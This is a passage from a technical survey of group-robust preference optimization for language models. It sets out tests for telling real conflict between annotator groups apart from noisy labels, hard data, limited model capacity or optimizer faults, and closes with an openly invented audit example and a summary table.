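Each prompt in the survey experiment names the country, so the model can learn opposed answers for different countries without fitting one at the expense of another. But the disagreement can still affect the group weights while the model is learning to tell the countries apart.

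Suppose three countries answer the same question. The first two prefer A, and the third prefers B. Let the model's margin for A in country g be u + v_g, where u is shared by all the countries and v_g is specific to country g. Both u and every v_g start at zero. The IPO loss pulls the three margins toward m, m and −m, and the model can reach all three targets, so the minimum worst-group excess is zero.

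With equal weights, the first gradient step moves u toward A, because two of the three countries prefer A. It also moves v₃ toward B by the same amount, so the third country's margin stays at zero while the other two margins grow. The third country's margin starts to grow only later, as u stops rising and v₃ continues to fall. All three losses eventually reach zero, but by then the running total of loss gaps has raised the third country's weight.

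With m = 1 and the same small step size for the model and the weights, the final weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. This calculation ignores the effect of the changing weights on the model, which would speed up the third country's learning. If the prompt didn't name the country, the weights would settle at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The two plots would end almost alike, even though the first model gives every country its preferred answer and the second is stuck at a margin of zero for every country. This match depends on the step sizes. Halving the weight step size would lower the third country's final weight to 0.40 in the first case but wouldn't change the settled weights in the second.

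Groups 2 and 5 may therefore be the countries whose popular answers most often differ from the others'. This would be disagreement but not preference conflict, since the model can serve everyone. The survey data could help check this, because it shows how often each country's top answer matches those of the other four.

### Artificial groups with known preferences

Ramesh and colleagues also ran experiments with two artificial groups, 300 comparisons and a policy with four parameters. The policy chooses one of eight actions, numbered 0 to 7, in a situation described by two numbers between 0 and 1. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of four features, with weights of (1, 3, 1, 3) for one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the other.

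In the main version, the features also come in a different order for each group. The two swaps cancel, so both groups give every action exactly the same reward. But the policy applies the same four parameters to both orderings, and parameters that suit one group work badly for the other. The trade-off between the groups comes only from how the experiment encodes their features.

Another version keeps the features in the same order, so the groups' preferences really differ and the policy cannot tell the groups apart. The reward formulas imply that, if the situations are spread evenly, in about a third of them one group's best action is 0 and the other's is 7. In the rest, the groups agree on the best action.

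In the main version, group-robust training gave a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training and led to better actions for the worst-off group. The advantage was largest when the groups differed both in size and in the kinds of responses they compared.

When the groups disagreed and compared different kinds of responses, group-robust DPO still chose the best actions for the worst-off group. Group-robust IPO reduced the worst-group loss but chose worse actions than ordinary IPO, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A group's weight could therefore fall along with its loss while the policy's choices for that group get worse. Their plots for these experiments show losses and reward errors but not weights, so it is unclear whether the weights behaved differently in the DPO and IPO versions.

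### When the minority is very small

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed shortly before group-robust DPO, also aims to help the worst-off group, but it keeps the separate reward-model stage. It fits one reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains the policy to raise the lowest average reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. In effect, the group with the lowest estimated reward has all the weight at any moment.

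Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this works poorly when the worst-off group is also small. They repeated the film-review experiment, in which the majority wants positive text and the minority wants short text, and varied the minority's share of the data. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority made up about 20%. The low scores came from a reward model trained on too few comparisons to be accurate, not from conflict, since the two preferences were compatible. The bound on the model's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the group's size.

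Their remedy is to learn a set of traits from everyone's comparisons and then estimate how much each group cares about each trait. (These amounts are also called weights, but they are not group weights.) They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF on new film-review data, mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. Both groups wanted short reviews, and the minority also wanted them to be positive. On mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly elaborate, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score for reviews and mathematics.

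| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped at every minority size on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower on mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so minority size cannot be the only influence. The quality of a particular reward model may matter as much.

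In the last row, the policy maximizes the lowest true reward, with no estimation error. The minority scores much higher under this policy, even on mathematics, where the groups want opposite styles. Much of the minority's disadvantage at small shares therefore comes from inaccurate reward models rather than the conflict itself.

A weight would be hard to interpret in these runs because it would follow the estimated reward. If the minority's reward model wrongly gives high scores to any text with numbered steps, the policy can learn to number its steps. The minority's estimated reward then rises and its weight disappears, even though its members are still dissatisfied. If the estimate is too low, the minority gets all the weight, but the policy trains toward the wrong target. Group-robust DPO has no separate reward models, but a model that memorizes a small group's comparisons can also lower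 that group's weight without serving it well.

Comparing rewards between groups is also a problem. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for that group, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability most widely over possible responses. Since adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't affect its ideal policy, this can hold only if the groups' rewards have a common baseline. When it does hold, the group with the weight tends to be the one with the weakest preferences, regardless of how far it is from the other groups.

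### The missing experiment

No published study seems to plant a known preference conflict and then test how well weight trajectories detect it. Ramesh and colleagues come close with two artificial groups whose preferences are identical in one version and opposed in another, under otherwise similar conditions. The mathematics groups of Mukherjee and colleagues would allow a similar test with a language model, since the researchers chose how much each group values brevity and could make the groups agree or disagree by any amount. Neither team reports how often someone looking only at the weights would correctly identify the conflict.

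## Which further tests can separate the explanations?

There is no published detection rate from which a team could judge how far to trust a collapsed or oscillating trajectory, so the team has to test the explanations on its own run. Each test below changes one thing, such as the optimizer's settings, the group labels or the model's size, and keeps the rest fixed. Most need extra training runs. Asking annotators again takes days but little computing, so the team can start it right away.

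### Other seeds and weight step sizes

The simplest check is to repeat the run with four seeds, and with a weight step size four times smaller and four times larger. Fine-tuning starts from a fixed reference model, so a new seed mainly changes the order of the examples. If a different group ends up with the weight each time, that order probably caused the collapse. If five groups were equally likely to lead by chance, the same group would lead all four runs only once in 125 times. Conflict, noisy labels and hard data would all keep the same group in the lead, so this test can identify an optimization fault but can't separate the other explanations.

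A smaller step size can also prevent a collapse just by making the loss gaps add up more slowly, so comparing the average loss gap across runs is safer than comparing the weights. If the average gap stays near 0.1 in every run, it is real, even if the weights collapse in only one of them.

When group weights oscillate, the period is the most useful thing to compare. In the quadratic example, quadrupling the weight step size halves the period, provided the step size is well above the threshold at which swings appear. Swings that follow the learning-rate schedule would keep the same period. Jumps caused by drawing a small group would occur at the same steps if the order of draws didn't change, but would be four times as high on a log scale. Conflict may still be present even if the swings vanish at a small step size.

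### Shuffled group labels

A global shuffle test means randomly reassigning the comparisons to groups of the same sizes as before and retraining. Any pattern that remains must come from the optimizer, the sampling or the group sizes. If the pattern disappears, some difference between the groups caused it, but the test can't identify which one because the shuffle removes all such differences at once. Two equally large groups that split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90 would both become 50 to 50 groups, with the same loss of 0.69. Noisy labels and hard prompts would also spread evenly over the groups.

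Shuffling within prompts is more selective. When people from several groups have compared the same two responses, one can shuffle their group labels for that pair only. Each group keeps its mix of prompts, so the shuffle preserves a pattern caused by hard prompts but removes one that depends on who answered, whether through conflict or careless annotators. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, shuffles this way because the variants of a profile share an effect that a global shuffle would ignore. It also warns that the measured quantity must be one that can change when the labels are shuffled. For example, swapping the names of two whole groups would leave the largest group weight unchanged.

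A team would need 19 shuffled runs, all less extreme than the real one, to conclude at the 5% level that the real run is unusual. Shuffling the labels and analyzing the answers directly takes much less compute because nothing has to be trained. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) did this to check whether annotators explain their decisions in consistently different ways. On one dataset, annotator identity accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation in features of the explanations, compared with 0.6% across 5,000 within-item shuffles, so the differences between annotators were small but clearly not due to chance.

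Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (*Are we chasing ghosts?*, 2026) used random splits of matching size as a baseline for polarization, which they measure by how far a second peak stands out in a comment's ratings. In two datasets with about five ratings per comment, some comments stayed polarized within every possible grouping of the raters. They estimate that a reliable analysis needs about 20 annotators per comment. Preference datasets rarely have that many, so a team would probably need to collect a small, heavily annotated set. The team should compare the groups separately on each prompt, because pooling prompts can hide disagreement. For example, if women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the two comments gives both groups the same two-peaked histogram.

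Another quick check is to compare agreement within groups with agreement in the whole pool. In DICES-350, a set of safety ratings in which every annotator rated every item, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found agreement of 0.14 to 0.25 within 13 demographic groups and 0.20 in the whole pool. If conflict between these groups caused most of the disagreement, agreement within them should be clearly higher than in the pool. A smaller difference could still matter. Four AI judges passed a test of whether they could replace annotators drawn from the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 groups, and two failed only with Latinx annotators.

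### One model per group

This test trains a separate model on each group's comparisons to estimate that group's loss floor, then trains a shared model to minimize the largest excess over those floors. Together, the separate models see each comparison as often as one ordinary run does, so the test takes about as much compute as two extra runs, plus tuning. If the largest excess is still high after this training, that points to conflict or to a model that is too small. Noisy labels alone usually leave a small excess under the DPO loss and none under a symmetric loss. If the excess is near zero but the original run served some group badly, either the optimizer failed in that run or unequal floors made group DRO weight the wrong groups.

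The result is only an estimate. The excess will look too large if training misses the best shared model, and too small if a group's floor is overestimated, which is common in small groups.

The separate models also allow a sharper test with little extra work. Each model can be tested on the other groups' labels for the same kinds of prompts. Suppose a model has learned a clean group's preferences, and 20% of another group's labels are wrong. The model should match about 80% of that group's labels if the two groups want the same things, and about 20% if they want opposite things. A poor model would score closer to 50%, so accuracy well below 50% can't come from random errors alone. It could still come from a team that misread the instructions and reversed its labels, which is one reason to talk to the annotators. The test should also be run separately for each topic, because wide agreement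 can hide a few topics on which the groups are opposed.

### A model that knows the group

Another test is to train the same model twice on the same data, once with the group's name in the prompt and once without. If the groups want different responses, including the name should greatly reduce the largest excess loss. If the labels are noisy, the reduction should be small, because the name only lets the model be less confident for the noisy group. If the data is hard or the optimization is faulty, the name should make little difference. The test takes one or two training runs.

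*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conditioned policy can achieve. The study used multiple-choice questions on which opposed preferences, such as taking or avoiding risks, call for different choices, and the prompt stated which preference to follow. On one of the study's datasets, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on only one side scored 99.33% on that side and 32.00% on the other. When trained on both sides, it scored 98.67% and 94.67%. Without the stated preference, a model giving one answer per question could average at most 50% across the two sides on questions where they call for different choices.

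Giving the policy a group's name can also lower its loss for reasons other than preference conflict. A conditioned policy could learn one team's reversed labels, or learn that longer answers happen to be accurate in one team's data and inaccurate in another's. Repeating the run with randomly assigned names shows how much of the improvement comes from the extra input alone. The comparison should use losses on new data rather than group weights, which can mislead even with a conditioned policy.

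### A larger model

Enlarging the model distinguishes conflict from a lack of capacity. If two groups split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90 on the same pairs, and the prompt doesn't name the group, their excess loss stays at 0.37 at any model size. If the original model was too small to handle both groups' prompts, the excess should shrink in a larger one. A larger model should also lower the floors if the data is hard, but not if the labels are noisy.

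These predictions apply to new comparisons, since a large model may memorize the training labels. This test also takes the most compute because it requires at least two model sizes and separate models for each group at each size. Teams that use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original model fixed, can enlarge those matrices before trying a larger model.

Wang and colleagues' results show why the separate models are necessary. On the same dataset, their best 3-billion-parameter model trained on both sides scored only 72.67% and 66.67%, far below the Llama model. The best models of that size trained on a single side scored 72.67% and 65.33%, so training on both sides did not lower the scores, and the questions were hard for a model of that kind. Without the single-side scores, the low results could have been mistaken for a small model's difficulty in fitting two opposed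 sides.

### Conflict measured directly

Several recent papers measure conflict during or before training without using group weights. A common measure is the gradient cosine, the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured it in sequential DPO, which trains a model on one objective and then on another. They used four datasets with two objectives each, and trained the objectives in both orders. The table compares the cosines from the later stage with the earlier stage's effect on the objective not yet trained. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the trained model favoured the winner more than the original model did, so 50% is neutral.

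| Dataset and order | Gradient cosine | Untrained objective after the earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.004 | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | −0.007 | 41.1% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | 0.000 | 51.2% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | −0.002 | 45.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.003 | 51.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.028 | 73.5% |
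| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 0.004 | 84.3% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | −0.001 | 85.8% |

The cosines hardly differ, but the effects on the other objective range from clear harm to strong help. When training on HH-RLHF moved from helpfulness to harmlessness, the average margin on helpfulness fell by 68.8%, although the cosine was almost zero. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of such losses, and suggest drift or differences in signal strength instead. They call the evidence suggestive because they measured only LoRA parameters, at five to eight points per run.

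Noise could also explain why the cosines are so close to zero. If the random error in each gradient estimate has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.05. Measuring the cosine between two separate batches from the same group would reveal this problem, because it would be about 0.1 instead of 1. Until someone reports that same-group cosine, a cosine near zero between two groups is weak evidence that they are compatible. Training a model on one objective and testing it on the other seems much more informative.

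*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts conflicts between rewards when a model learns to use software tools. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response earns separate rewards for correctness, length and, in some runs, format. One measure of conflict is the share of responses that are above the batch average on one reward and below it on another. Whether a response counts as a conflict depends heavily on the other responses in the batch. Enlarging the batch from 4 to 64 changed the classification of 16% of the responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

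Their other measure is the share of response pairs, excluding ties, in which each response scores higher on a different reward. Whether a pair conflicts depends only on its two responses, so this measure is easier to apply to people. One could count how often the majorities of two groups choose different responses from the same pair.

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, diagnose conflict before training. They call their method CoDPO. A pair conflicts if the preferred response scores worse than the rejected one on a separate criterion, such as length or correctness. Their diagnostic is the total improvement on that criterion across the other pairs, divided by the total worsening across conflict pairs. If this ratio is below 1, they expect DPO to make the model worse on the criterion. For example, if the preferred response is 100 characters longer than the rejected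 one in 60 pairs and 200 characters shorter in 40, and shorter is better, the ratio is 8,000/6,000, or 1.33. The model should then not become wordier, even though most pairs conflict.

For all six datasets, the diagnostic correctly predicted whether DPO would noticeably worsen the criterion. The datasets' conflict rates ranged from 2.5% to 71%. The diagnostic was less accurate about how much weight the conflict pairs could keep before the model got worse. For one set of mathematics problems, it predicted a limit of 0.80, but the limit found in experiments was about 0.50.

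None of these figures measures conflict between people. In 57% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that Liu and Yan used, the response rated more helpful was also longer. Their criterion rewards brevity, so these pairs count as conflicts even if every annotator agreed that the longer response was better. Two groups can also disagree completely about which response is more helpful while all the automatic scores agree.

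### Asking the same annotators again

A team can check for noisy labels by having annotators in each group relabel a few hundred of their own comparisons after a delay, without seeing their earlier answers. If wrong labels caused the collapse, the group with the weight should change its answers more often than the others, whereas annotators whose preferences conflict with another group's should mostly repeat theirs. The test needs no training run, but it needs access to the original annotators.

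*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like responses that use personal information, includes a small repeat test. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

Repeat agreement can be turned into an error rate. If each answer differs from a person's settled preference with probability ε, independently each time, two answers agree with probability A = (1 − ε)² + ε². Solving for the smaller error rate gives

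ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

Agreement of 68% corresponds to an error rate of 20%, the same rate as in the earlier examples with noisy labels. The rate is about 15% for strong preferences and about 29% for slight ones. With only 75 pairs, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. The formula also assumes that people have a settled preference and don't remember their previous answer.

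Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who proposed the annotator inconsistency ratio, found that the same person gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of the suitable pairs in PRISM, a large preference dataset, and 36% in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They judged that 25 of 44 such inconsistencies on identical material in PRISM were answers with no real opinion behind them and 14 were opinions formed on the spot.

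In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their differences from other annotators were not just random noise. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering could also remove people who sincerely hold a more permissive view but answer inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering would improve the resulting reward models.

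They also found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency. If that holds elsewhere, careless answers may be spread fairly evenly across demographic groups, and so be unlikely to shift the weight toward one of them. Groups defined by employer or annotation team could still differ a lot in how carefully they answer. They also point out that consistency checks can't detect people who interpret the question differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and clearer instructions might remove what looks like a conflict of values.

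### When disagreement is not an error

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that much disagreement is valid. They asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority support. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

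The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that both answers can make sense. The method is still useful for detecting conflict. If two groups choose different winners but accept each other's choices, a single model can give both of them something acceptable, but a dataset that records only winners would make the groups look opposed.

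Model-based noise estimates can count such disagreement as error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that are unlikely under a trained model's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another human preference dataset, but only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. In the earlier population with the 80 to 20 split, a model fitted to everyone would favour A. A tool that flagged every choice of B would flag 26% of the labels, even though none were mistakes, and more than two thirds of those labels would come from the minority.

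Pan and colleagues also score each response on its own, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two responses is better. If the winner counts as good and the loser as bad, one response in a pair of poor ones is still labeled "good", and a model that rates it bad may be right. Asking people to label the same pairs again could check the estimate. If 39% of the labels were random errors, people would give the same answer again only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

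### An imagined audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company uses group-robust DPO to train an assistant on 10,000 comparisons from four regional teams, and the prompts don't name the team. The South team supplied 1,500 of the comparisons. After 4,000 updates with a weight step size of 0.01, South has 97% of the weight and each of the other teams has 1%. A manager concludes that South wants a different assistant.

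The average loss gap behind these weights is (log 97)/(0.01 × 4,000), or 0.11. South leads with all four seeds the company tries. With a step size of 0.0025, South ends with only 53% of the weight, but the average gap is nearly the same, at 0.12, so the optimizer is not the cause of South's lead. In five runs with globally shuffled team labels, no team gets more than 36%.

All four teams labelled the same 300 pairs. South's answers match the majority of the other teams on 71% of these pairs, while the other teams' rates are around 85%. When the answers were shuffled among the teams within each pair, none of 1,000 shuffles gave any team a rate as low as South's, so the difference comes from who answered, not from harder prompts. The manager's explanation could still be correct given these results.

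Separate models give a loss floor of 0.55 for South and about 0.41 for the other teams. The largest excess loss under the best shared model the company can find is only 0.05, which suggests that South's labels are harder for any model to predict. A model trained on the other three teams' labels matches 74% of South's labels on most topics, but 38% on customer complaints, which make up 120 of South's comparisons.

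The company then repeats 200 comparisons with each team. South gives the same answer 66% of the time and the others 82%, which implies error rates of about 22% and 10%. Those rates alone would put the floors about 0.2 apart, more than enough to explain the observed difference of 0.14. On complaints, however, South repeats its answers 85% of the time. The annotators all understood the instructions, but South's explain that they want the assistant to offer a refund first, while the other teams want it to ask what went wrong.

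Naming the team in the prompt reduces South's excess loss on complaints from 0.40 to 0.03 and changes little elsewhere. Doubling the model's size without naming the team leaves that loss at 0.39, so the original model's size does not explain it.

The manager was right about complaints but wrong about the collapse. Complaints are 8% of South's comparisons, so the conflict adds only about 0.03 to South's loss. Most of the 0.11 gap comes from unreliable labels. The company should find out why South's labels are unreliable and collect them again. It should also name the team when the assistant handles complaints. Keeping the collapsed model would give every region South's policy on refunds and fit the rest of the assistant to the least reliable labels.

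### The tests side by side

The table gives, for each explanation, the result expected if it alone applied. In a mixture like the imagined audit, results can differ by topic.

| Test | Preference conflict | Noisy labels | Hard data | Model too small | Optimization fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the seed and weight step size | Same group leads, similar loss gap | Same group leads, similar loss gap | Same group leads, similar loss gap | Same group leads, similar loss gap | Leader or pattern changes |
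| Shuffle group labels globally | Pattern disappears | Pattern disappears | Pattern disappears | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |
| Shuffle group labels within prompts | Pattern disappears | Disappears if certain annotators are careless | Pattern remains | Remains if the groups' prompts differ | Pattern remains |
| Compute the minimum worst-group excess | Above zero, large if conflict is strong | Usually small; zero with a symmetric loss | Near zero | Above zero | Near zero |
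| Test each group's model on the others | Below 50% on contested topics | Lower, but above 50% | Closer to 50% | Above 50% where prompts are similar | Above 50% |
| Name the group in the prompt | Excess falls sharply | Excess falls slightly | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Enlarge the model | Excess remains on new data | Floors remain on new data | Floors fall | Excess falls | No consistent change |
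| Ask the same annotators again | Most repeat their answers | Many change their answers | Most repeat their answers | Most repeat their answers | Most repeat their answers |
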